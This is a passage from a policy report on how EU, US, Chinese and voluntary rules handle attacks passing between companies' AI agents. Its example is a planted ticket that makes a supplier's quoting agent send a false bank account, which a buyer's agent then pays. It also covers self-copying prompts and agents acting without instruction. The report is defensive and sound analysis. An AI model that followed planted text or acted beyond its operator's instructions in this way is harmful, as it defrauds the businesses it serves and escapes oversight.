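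The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment makes this applicable. Developers know that language models sometimes follow planted text, even when their instructions warn against it, so a strict interpretation would keep many agents off the market. A looser one would accept the weakness if the manufacturer limited what a deceived agent could do, for example by preventing it from changing bank details. The looser interpretation seems more workable, and it would turn a general security duty into almost a limit on what agents are authorized to do.

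The Act's reporting duty could already apply to the supplier's case if a vendor sold the quoting agent as installed software. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a known case of an attacker exploiting the agent through a ticket would probably count. The vendor would have 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report would be due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, which could take a long time for a weakness that no patch removes completely.

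The vendor must also inform affected users of its product. Here those users are the supplier and perhaps other companies that run the same quoting agent. The buyer only receives the agent's quotes, so the vendor owes the buyer no warning and probably doesn't know that the buyer exists.

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act overlap for agents that are both high-risk AI systems and products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. If such an agent meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the authorities must treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule too, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers that rule. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu indicates that the risk assessment should then include AI-specific weaknesses such as poisoned data and adversarial attacks. The assessment's value for chains of agents will depend on whether assessors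 look beyond the individual product.

### Companies in critical sectors and finance

NIS2, an EU directive on network security, covers companies instead of products. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, food and digital services. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, but several missed the deadline, so the exact duties depend on the country.

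The directive requires a covered buyer to control access to its systems, manage its assets, check whether its security works and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. These duties are broad enough to include the supplier's quoting agent. An authority could reasonably ask why a company let a purchasing agent accept new bank details without any check. But the directive does not specifically require that check, and it focuses on direct suppliers, which leaves out whoever provides information to the supplier's agent.

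After a significant incident, the company has to warn its national authority or response team within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours and send a final report within a month. The €180,000 loss may be too small to make the incident significant. For cloud providers, online marketplaces and certain other digital companies, an EU regulation sets one threshold at a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The buyer's loss would reach that threshold only if its turnover was below €3.6 million, although other effects of the attack could make the incident significant.

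NIS2 also has one of the few rules that could lead a supplier to warn its customers. If a significant cyber threat may affect the people who use a company's services, the company must, where applicable, tell them what they can do about it. A planted ticket that keeps adding a false account to everyone's quotes seems to be such a threat. The supplier would have this duty only if it belonged to a covered sector, and it could warn customers only after noticing the ticket.

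DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, is the most detailed of these laws and has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. A financial company must map its information systems and how they depend on one another, limit access to what each task needs, keep logs, test its systems, and keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). An agent rented from a software vendor belongs in that register. If the buyer were a bank ordering office furniture, the supplier's quoting agent probably would not belong there, because the bank is buying furniture and the agent only helps to sell it. A register that met the legal requirements would then omit the handoff that led to the loss.

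Financial companies must report major incidents to their regulator. They must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The false payment would pass one of the tests for a major incident, a loss above €100,000, but the attack would also have to affect a critical service and meet a further test, such as harm to many clients. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the company must tell them promptly. This duty does not require a bank to warn the supplier's other buyers.

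When personal data leaks, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a company that processes data for a client to tell that client. The client then generally has 72 hours to inform the regulator and may have to tell the people whose data leaked. These rules would cover a leak like the one in Keysight's demonstration, in which a booking agent sent a traveller's card details to an attacker, but usually not a leak of a company's bank account number.

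### Who bears the €180,000

Which company loses the money depends mainly on their contract and on national law, since none of these laws settles it. A buyer who pays the wrong person normally still owes the seller, so victims of invoice fraud sometimes have to pay twice. Here the buyer has a better defence than most, because the false number came in an authentic quote from the supplier's own agent.

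In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. In 2018 a US appeals court considered the case of a car dealer that had paid about $736,000 to a fraudster who had taken over the seller's email. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether each side had taken ordinary care. Neither case involved two agents, but together they suggest that the supplier would have to answer for its agent's quote, though it might still recover something if the buyer had ignored an obvious warning, such as a sudden change of bank account. The companies could avoid much of this argument by agreeing that no new account is valid until a person confirms it.

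The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help a buyer that has paid the wrong account. The buyer's loss is purely financial, and only natural persons can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. The directive could matter if an agent-to-agent attack injured somebody, for example by altering instructions to a medical device. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer remains liable even if an attacker's act contributed to the damage.

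A payment rule unrelated to AI might have prevented the loss. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name of the intended recipient with the name on the account before they send a transfer in euros. The purchasing agent would have named the supplier, and the bank would have reported that the account belonged to someone else. The protection is incomplete because a company can opt out when it submits payments in batches, and the payer can go ahead despite a warning. A careless design might even let the purchasing agent dismiss the warning. Still, the only false fact in this case was who owned the account, and the payment rule requires a check of that fact, while the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act do not.

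### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on the security of AI agents and no single cybersecurity law for private companies. If the supplier and the buyer were American, their duties would come from sector rules, state laws and the general powers of regulators.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the injury outweighs the practice's benefits. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that this power covers poor data security. The FTC might therefore pursue a vendor that advertised a purchasing agent as secure but let any outsider redirect its payments. However, the law does not specify which security measures a company must take, and the FTC usually acts after the harm. Because the FTC focuses on consumers, it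 is also unlikely to take up a dispute between two large businesses.

Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require companies listed on a US stock exchange to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For most listed companies, €180,000 is too little to be material. The disclosure also goes to investors, and would reach the supplier's other customers only if they happened to read it.

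In 2022, Congress passed CIRCIA, an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure. It requires companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but this duty doesn't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

A few state laws apply to agents. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't require companies to secure their systems, but it would stop the supplier from blaming its agent's autonomy. Another California law, in force since the same month, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks rather than on losses such as a diverted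 payment.

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies requires an inventory of information systems, limited access rights, records that can reveal an attack, yearly penetration tests and a policy for outside service providers. A covered company must notify the state's financial regulator within 72 hours of certain incidents, including some that occur at a service provider. Like DORA, the regulation applies to the company and its technology suppliers, so it would barely cover a message from a furniture seller's agent.

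The law is clearer on whether an agent's promises can bind a company. Federal law and the laws of nearly every state recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agent's action is attributable to the company. Congress wrote the federal law in 2000 with much simpler programs in mind. That law would help the buyer show that the supplier had made the quote, but it does not settle who pays when a third party has manipulated the agent.

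### China

China's Cybersecurity Law is broader than the American rules because it covers almost any organisation that runs a network. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months and protect their systems according to how important they are. A company that discovers a security flaw in its network product or service must fix it, inform users promptly and report it to the authorities. If the flaw were in a supplier's quoting agent, the supplier should hear about it, but it is as doubtful as under EU law whether the buyer also counts as a "user" of that agent.

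China can require much faster reporting than the EU. Under measures in force since November 2025, network operators generally have four hours to report an incident above a set level of severity, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. One of the thresholds is a direct loss of 5 million yuan, several times the loss in the example. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would probably not apply to either agent, because they cover services offered to the public and exclude systems that companies use only internally. Their application to the quoting agent is less clear if any member of the public can request a quote.

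### The laws and the six requirements

The table shows how directly the main laws impose each of the six requirements. "Explicit" means the law or its detailed rules name a comparable measure, though often for a product or a company's own systems rather than a chain of agents. "General" means a broader security duty could reasonably include the measure. The last column counts notices to other companies or to users, but not reports to authorities or disclosures to investors.

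| Law | List handoffs | Limit authority | Preserve provenance | Test chains | Keep traceable logs | Notify downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Explicit, for links to other AI systems | General | General | Explicit, for one system | Explicit | Explicit, to deployers |
| AI Act: generated text | None | None | Explicit, but only that AI produced it | None | None | None |
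| AI Act: models with systemic risk | None | General | None | Explicit, for the model | None | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mostly from December 2027) | Explicit, for components | General | General | Explicit, for the product | Explicit | Explicit, to users of the product |
| NIS2 | General | Explicit | None | General | General | Explicit, to users of the service |
| DORA | Explicit, for ICT systems and contracts | Explicit | General | Explicit, for own systems | Explicit | Explicit, to clients |
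| GDPR (personal data only) | General | General | None | General | General | Explicit, to client companies and individuals |
| Product Liability Directive | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| US: FTC Act | None | General | None | General | General | None |
| US: SEC disclosure rules | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| New York financial regulation | Explicit, for information systems | Explicit | None | Explicit, for own systems | Explicit | None |
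| China: Cybersecurity Law | None | General | None | General | Explicit | Explicit, to users of a flawed product |

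## What standards and official guidance cover

Binding law leaves much of the detail to voluntary texts. NIS2, for example, requires a covered company to consider its direct suppliers' weaknesses but does not specify how to treat a quote written by a supplier's agent. A regulator or court may look to published standards to decide what was reasonable. As of December 2026, several of these texts mention connections between agents, but most of them concern agents that one organisation controls. The American projects that come closest to addressing this attack are still drafts or plans.

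### NIST's questions and the replies

NIST writes security guidance that many American companies follow voluntarily, and federal agencies have to apply some of it. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI asked which threats affect systems of several agents but not single agents, and how companies manage an agent's dealings with outside parties, including other agents, which is the buyer's situation when it requests a quote. Neither question was among the nine that CAISI told respondents to prioritise if they had little time.

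Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, reported wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that companies must adapt established security practices. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards, but mostly did not want a new regime. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks.

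In February CAISI started a wider programme, introduced in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), lists three strands: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity to people and one another. The Initiative is a plan of work, so it contains no requirements for companies to comply with.

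### Agent identity

The most developed part of NIST's work concerns identity. In February its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, proposed a project on the subject. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed five areas to explore:

- telling agents apart from people and from each other
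- controlling what each agent may do
- linking an agent's delegated access to a particular user
- logging which agent took which action
- tracking the provenance of prompts and input data, so that a system can take it into account before an agent acts

These areas correspond to three of the six requirements: limited authority, preserved provenance and traceable logs. Traceable logs are especially relevant because a payment system could hold a payment if the logs showed that the account number came from a stranger's ticket.

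However, the project will start with agents inside a company, where the company has more control, and will not initially deal with "external agents from untrusted sources". An invoice-reading agent and a payment agent in the same accounts department are in scope. The supplier's quoting agent probably isn't, although a buyer might argue that an approved supplier is a trusted source. That argument would bring the supplier's agent into scope but would not help the buyer much, since trust in the supplier let the false number through.

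In August two members of the project team gave more practical advice in the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*. They recommended that each agent have its own identity and credentials, that credentials expire quickly, and that access be as narrow as possible. Google's repository shows the value of separate identities and credentials, since its agents posted from an account that the software treated as a trusted collaborator.

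The post also mentions two technical standards that could limit authority along a chain:

- **Transaction Tokens**, which are still in development, carry details of the original request from one service or agent to the next. They are meant to ensure that authority narrows as agents delegate it. If a person asks an agent to pay one invoice, an agent further down the chain should not be able to use that request to change salaries.
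- **Rich Authorization Requests** let a program ask for permission to do one specific thing instead of requesting broad access. The standard's own example is a payment that names the amount, the recipient and the recipient's account.

A permission that specific would stop an agent from redirecting a payment after someone had approved it. It would not protect the buyer if the purchasing agent copied the account number from the false quote into the request, because the approval would then cover a payment to the attacker. The buyer would need to compare the number with a record that the supplier's agent could not alter.

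The same post warns against relying too much on human approval, because people who receive constant requests start to approve them automatically. OpenClaw users have reported a similar problem.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the Center has released a summary of comments and opened an online resource hub, but it is still collecting comments and has not yet drafted a project description. The project would eventually produce a voluntary guide to a working example that companies could copy.

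### Security controls for several agents

NIST has proposed a set of security controls for multi-agent systems but has not published a draft. The controls would come from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems. An "overlay" selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

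The project dates from August 2025, when NIST published a concept paper. Only one overlay has even an outline, from January 2026. It covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project's next announcement, on 20 October, was about its name. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so recent NIST documents use "super intelligence" for ordinary systems.

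An overlay for several agents could be valuable because the catalogue already contains a starting point for each of the six requirements:

| Requirement | Existing control in SP 800-53 | What an overlay would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| List handoffs | Document and approve exchanges of information with other systems | Shared memory, comments and other informal handoffs |
| Limit authority | Give users and programs only the access they need | Limits that follow a task from agent to agent |
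| Preserve provenance | Record the origin of systems, components and their data | The origin of text inside a message |
| Test chains | Carry out penetration tests | Text planted with one agent and followed to the last |
| Keep traceable logs | Record events and who caused them | The text that led to each action |
| Notify downstream | Agree with suppliers on notice of a compromise | Notice that an agent's earlier output was false |

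A company could apply these controls to its agents now, but it would have to work out for itself that, for instance, a comment that triggers another agent counts as an exchange between systems. Two companies might reach different conclusions, and an auditor would have no official text for deciding between them.

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework for AI. The framework lists security outcomes that organisations use to plan and assess their work. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, after the comment period, but its publication record for the profile lists only the preliminary one.

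The underlying framework is fairly helpful here because its outcomes include maps of internal and external data flows, security exercises with suppliers, and notice to outside parties after an incident. These are general enough to cover agents, but each company has to decide how to apply them. For example, a map that showed a connection between the buyer and the supplier would satisfy the wording, even if it didn't show that customers could write to the agent at the other end.

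NIST's newest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), updates the agency's vocabulary for classifying attacks on AI. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with a separate index for such attacks. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary could help stop vendors from counting different things under the same name. NIST intends the draft to inform later standards, but it doesn't set a level of security that companies must reach.

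### Incidents without an attacker

In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance on what to do when an agent goes wrong. Unlike most of NIST's agent work, the document is finished. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

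Several of its ten practices would help against an attack that passes between agents. The agencies recommend that operators:

- give each agent only the access it needs
- limit communication between agents to intended channels
- look for places where an agent could leave something that persists
- prepare a way to stop agents quickly
- set up a channel through which outsiders can report problems

Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that the recommended practices for operators also include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident. Of the American guidance, this comes closest to a warning system for companies further down a supply chain.

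The agencies define a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. According to a footnote, they treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The supplier's case therefore falls outside the definition, because the quoting agent followed an attacker's planted text. The buyer's payment seems to fall outside it too, because the purchasing agent did what its operator had asked, using a false number.

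The distinction makes sense for the agencies' purpose, because an agent that escapes its limits without outside prompting raises different questions from one that a criminal has tricked, and NIST's existing guidance on ordinary cybersecurity incidents would cover the second case. But the new document on agents excludes such attacks, and the older guidance was not written with handoffs in mind. A company would do best to use both, and to apply the containment and warning practices whether or not an attacker was involved, because it may not know which kind of incident it has until it has traced the agent's action back to its source.

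Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. That criticism applies especially to the supplier's customers, who don't run the deceived agent, can't see its logs and may learn of the attack only when the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

### The Five Eyes and Singapore

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026) is guidance for companies that use agents, published by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It sorts the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and unclear accountability. The structural group includes failures that spread from one agent to others.

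The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving every agent a verified identity and short-lived credentials, encrypting messages between agents, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. Encryption and identity checks would not have stopped the supplier's genuine agent from sending the false number. Starting with low-risk tasks is probably more useful advice for the buyer, because a purchasing agent that could pay only small sums to existing accounts would have lost little or nothing.

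Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also covers mistakes that spread from one agent to others that rely on it, such as a wrong inventory figure that leads other agents to order too much stock. That example involves no attacker, but false data planted by an attacker would spread in much the same way.

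The framework also gives more specific advice on chains than most of the other texts. It recommends testing agents together as well as separately, recording who delegated authority to an agent, and keeping an agent's permissions within those of the person it acts for. That last rule would not have stopped the Now Assist attack, which ran with an administrator's permissions.

In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency sought comment on a companion text about securing agents. It recommends mapping an agent system's workflow, then tracing how untrusted data could move through it, which is very close to calculating how far an attacker's text can reach. Neither Singaporean text is binding or gives a company a way to see beyond its own side of a handoff with another firm.

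### ETSI and ISO

Formal standards bodies have published more precisely worded texts. Around the turn of 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI. It grew out of a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. It applies to AI in general, so it has no separate chapter on agents.

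Some of its requirements fit handoffs well. Developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets, including how those assets connect to and depend on one another. An AI system that interacts with other systems, inside or outside the organisation, must have only the permissions it needs there. Operators must keep logs that support an investigation. The standard also recommends that operators help users and other affected parties contain an incident, under a process agreed in contracts.

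An operator that completed the inventory properly would have to record that its quoting agent reads customer tickets and sends quotes to buyers. However, the inventory covers only the operator's own connections, and the rules on data origin mainly concern the data developers use to build a model. In a standard, "must" also applies only to organisations that want to claim conformity, unless a law or contract refers to the standard.

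ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 that an outside auditor can certify a company against. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. Its controls include event logs, records of where data came from, duties for suppliers, and a plan for telling users about incidents.

A certificate shows that an organisation's management system meets the standard, but not that a particular agent resists planted text, and the company may have limited the certificate to some of its activities. The supplier could hold a valid certificate while its quoting agent was sending out the attacker's account number. A buyer should ask what the certificate covers and whether anyone tested the agent that writes the quotes. ISO's more specific guide to security threats against AI, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a draft in 2025.

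### Catalogues of attacks

The OWASP list of ten risks for agents has the most detailed description of how agents can harm one another. Besides entries on communication, supply chains and privilege, it has one on cascading failures, in which a fault in one agent spreads to others and grows. Because that entry concerns how a fault spreads rather than how it starts, it covers false figures as well as hidden instructions. It would apply more naturally to an *AgentWorm* outbreak across thousands of agents than to a single wrong payment.

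OWASP suggests defences for each entry. For messages between agents, they include mutual authentication, signatures and checks for altered instructions. For supply chains, they include inventories of components, signed tool descriptions and an emergency switch that disables a compromised tool or agent connection everywhere at once. For cascades, they include limits on how far an action can spread, independent checks before important steps, and replaying recorded agent actions in a copy of the system to see whether they would set off a chain of failures. The replay is one of the few published suggestions for testing a whole chain.

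MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. It breaks attacks into steps so that defenders can describe what happened in shared terms, much as MITRE ATT&CK does for conventional intrusions. Its techniques include prompt injection, poisoning an agent's context, changing an agent's configuration and prompts that copy themselves. An investigator could describe most of the attack in *AgentWorm* with those four. One of the catalogue's countermeasures restricts an agent's use of tools once untrusted data is involved, which is the main idea behind information-flow control.

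Companies cannot be certified against either catalogue. There is no "OWASP compliant" status comparable to an ISO certificate, because OWASP has not set a pass mark or appointed anyone to check. A vendor that claims to cover all ten risks may mean only that its product has some feature related to each. The catalogues are more useful for deciding what to test. For example, a buyer could ask a supplier to show what happens when planted text enters the supplier's quoting agent through a ticket. The buyer could then follow the resulting quote into its own purchasing agent.

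### What the protocols require

Unlike the other texts, the A2A and MCP specifications have parts that developers must follow for their software to work together. Both use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. The table sorts the main security provisions of A2A 1.0 and MCP's November 2025 specification.

| Protocol | Mandatory | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
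| A2A | Encrypt connections in production; authenticate requests by the method the agent card declares; check that the caller may make the request | Sign agent cards; verify the signature before trusting a card |
| MCP | Check the inputs to tools; refuse access tokens issued for a different server; treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Use the protocol's authorisation system at all; let a person refuse a tool call; check tool results before the model reads them; log the use of tools |

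The mandatory provisions mostly protect connections and credentials. They make it harder for a stranger to call an agent, read its traffic or reuse a stolen token. MCP's token rule also addresses an old form of the confused deputy problem, in which a server accepts a credential meant for another service and passes it on.

The provisions on content are mostly recommendations. The most relevant to a handoff is MCP's advice to check a tool's results before they reach the model, because the purchasing agent could have compared the account number with the supplier's approved account at that point. MCP does not define a sufficient check, and it would be hard to define one for every kind of tool. NIST also notes that MCP warns against using its feature for follow-up questions to ask users for sensitive information. Unit 42's demonstration over A2A exploited similar questions, but an agent answered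 them instead of a person.

A2A requires a server to check a caller's permissions but lets the server's operator decide what to permit. Operators need this flexibility because a bank and a furniture seller need different policies, but it also means that two agents can both follow the specification while one allows far more than the other expects. Neither protocol requires a message to include a record of the text that shaped it or provides a standard way to warn every later recipient that a result was false.

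### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, but it has deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

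The Accord does not directly apply to a company that only deploys agents. The supplier and the buyer have not signed it, so neither has to hire an auditor or meet the coming standards, even if both run their agents on a signatory's model. They might benefit if the audits led a developer to make its models more resistant to planted text. But an auditor examining the developer would have no reason to look at which tickets the supplier's agent reads or which accounts the buyer's agent can pay.

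The Accord could matter more for the agents that signatories use themselves. Google is a signatory, and the agents in its Agent Development Kit repository were its own. If the minimum standards, which are not due until the end of January, cover a company's internal use of agents, an auditor could ask whether one agent can start a more powerful one through a comment. But the auditor may never see such a repository if the standards cover only the development of the most capable models.

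### The texts and the six requirements

As in the table of laws, "explicit" means that a text names a comparable measure, and "general" means that broader advice could include it. Here, the explicit measures are often only recommendations. The table leaves out NIST's request for information and its classification of attacks, because the first consists of questions and the second defines terms.

| Text | Status | List handoffs | Limit authority | Preserve provenance | Test chains | Keep traceable logs | Notify downstream |
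|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCCoE agent identity project | Concept paper; no draft guide | General | Explicit | Explicit | None | Explicit | None |
| Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft | Explicit, for data flows | Explicit | General | General | Explicit | Explicit, to outside parties |
| NIST overlay for multi-agent systems | Proposed | Not drafted | Not drafted | Not drafted | Not drafted | Not drafted | Not drafted |
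| Incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | Final; attacks by prompt injection mostly excluded | General | Explicit | None | General | General | Explicit, to affected parties |
| Five Eyes guidance | Final | General | Explicit | General | General | Explicit | General |
| Singapore's framework | Final | General | Explicit | General | Explicit | Explicit | General |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | Explicit, for own assets | Explicit | Explicit, mainly for training data | Explicit, for one system | Explicit | Explicit, to users and affected parties |
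| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final; certifiable | General | General | Explicit, for data | General | Explicit | Explicit, to users |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Final | Explicit, for components | Explicit | Explicit, for components | Explicit | Explicit | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Final; updated regularly | Explicit, for components | Explicit | Explicit, for datasets | General | Explicit | None |
| A2A 1.0 | Final | None | General | None | None | General | None |
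| MCP, November 2025 | Final | None | Explicit, for access tokens | None | None | Explicit, but only recommended | None |
| White House Accord | Signed; control standards due January 2027 | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |

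## Why the rules lag and what is proposed

No law or finished standard requires companies to take all six measures when one firm's agent hands something to another's. This is partly because the attack is new. The other reasons concern who controls a handoff, what anyone can count or test, and how willing governments are to regulate AI.

### A young attack

Regulators had little evidence before late 2025. The worm experiments of 2024 ran in small simulations, and AppOmni didn't publish its test of ServiceNow's agents until November 2025. In its March 2026 comment to NIST, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the threats it described came from its own research and testing "rather than observed incidents", and that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. This was slightly too reassuring, because the attack on Cline had reached customers almost three weeks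 earlier. That attack involved only one agent, however, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic on attacks between agents.

The SolarWinds attack became public in December 2020. The years that followed give a rough idea of how long it takes to make rules for a new kind of attack.

| Date | Step | Months after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | A US executive order calls for security rules on software that the government buys | 5 |
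| February 2022 | NIST publishes its updated guide to secure software development | 14 |
| September 2022 | The White House tells agencies to obtain security attestations from suppliers; the EU proposes the Cyber Resilience Act | 21 |
| June 2024 | The first attestations, for critical software, fall due | 42 |
| September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin | 69 |
| December 2027 | Most of the Act's other duties begin | 84 |

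By December 2026, 13 months had passed since AppOmni's report. At the same point after SolarWinds, the United States had an executive order but did not yet require attestations from suppliers. If rules for agents took as long, the first binding duties would arrive between 2029 and 2031. The present delay is therefore not unusual, even when measured from the experiments of 2024.

The comparison is limited because no attack between agents has put as much pressure on lawmakers as SolarWinds did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum article *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?*, SolarWinds gave foreign attackers access to more than 200 organisations, including three US government departments. SolarWinds also did not cause every later rule. The EU proposed NIS2 three days after the attack became public, so officials must have drafted it earlier.

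The parts of the problem that agencies have postponed suggest that handoffs between companies are difficult to regulate as well as new. NIST asked about multi-agent systems in January 2026, only two months after AppOmni's report. But NIST is starting its identity project with agents inside one company, and after 16 months it still has no draft of its proposed controls for multi-agent systems.

### A connection that nobody controls

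Laws usually assign duties to whoever controls something, such as a product's maker, a network's operator or a model's developer. In the supplier example, the supplier controls the quoting agent, the buyer controls the purchasing agent, and neither controls the whole path from the ticket to the payment. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act divides duties along the value chain but does not define an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with liability, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice.

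Companies have not settled the matter either. Anthropic compares a chain of handoffs between agents to a software supply chain and says there is no established way to verify what passes along it. Its customers in regulated industries are asking which permissions a second agent should inherit and whether the first agent's credentials should be passed to a third. Anthropic says the answers will depend on the design.

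This explanation fits the gap well, but law can regulate connections. The euro area's check of payees' names and the GDPR's rules for data processors both do so, because lawmakers identified a party that could carry out the duty. Lawmakers have not yet identified such a party for most handoffs between agents.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on risks from groups of agents, cites corporate law as a hopeful precedent because it can hold a firm liable as a single entity without blaming one employee. That approach would work for an invoice reader and a payment agent in the same accounts department, but it would not settle a dispute between a supplier and a buyer, because no single firm is responsible for both agents.

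### Nothing to count and no test to pass

An attack between agents can also go uncounted in the statistics. NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, defines a cybersecurity incident as something done "without lawful authority" that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Anthropic objects that an agent with valid permissions can do harm without breaching any of the three. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Microsoft made the same objection.

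Their complaint concerns agents that go wrong without an attacker. An attack through a handoff does have one, so the old definition probably covers the planted ticket at the supplier. It may not cover the payment, because the buyer's agent had authority to pay and nobody broke into the buyer's systems. The supplier might record a prompt injection and the buyer an ordinary payment fraud, and no database would then show that both were part of one attack that passed between two agents.

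Specialists disagree about how much has to change. According to the programme for a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services planned to argue that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline". Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for agents, accepted the usual stages of incident response but named a weakness in each. For instance, cutting off part of a network may not stop an agent, so responders must limit its authority, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct a run unless the company prepared for this beforehand. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying who is responsible for what.

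Better incident counts might not have produced rules any sooner. One very serious case, SolarWinds, led the US government to act within five months, without waiting for statistics. Counts matter more for choosing between rules, since without them nobody can tell whether a duty prevents enough losses to justify its cost.

The lack of an accepted test is a stronger explanation, partly because organisations with opposing views on regulation agree about it. Anthropic says that most benchmarks try artificial attacks on a model in isolation, and that each realistic test requires custom engineering, which makes results hard to compare. TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, calls evaluation one of the "most important and underdeveloped areas in agent security". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI and wants binding rules, warns in its *NIST RFI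 Response* (Mallah, 2026) that certifying agents one at a time produces a false sense of security.

The lack of a test mainly explains why no one can certify a chain of agents as safe. Even without an agreed pass mark, a government could require companies to keep logs or warn their customers.

### Different governments, the same gap

American policy relies mostly on voluntary measures. NIST said the answers to its questions would inform voluntary guidelines, and FPF describes a patchwork of guidance, certifications and procurement rules rather than a single statute on AI and cybersecurity. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement that followed SolarWinds and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers.

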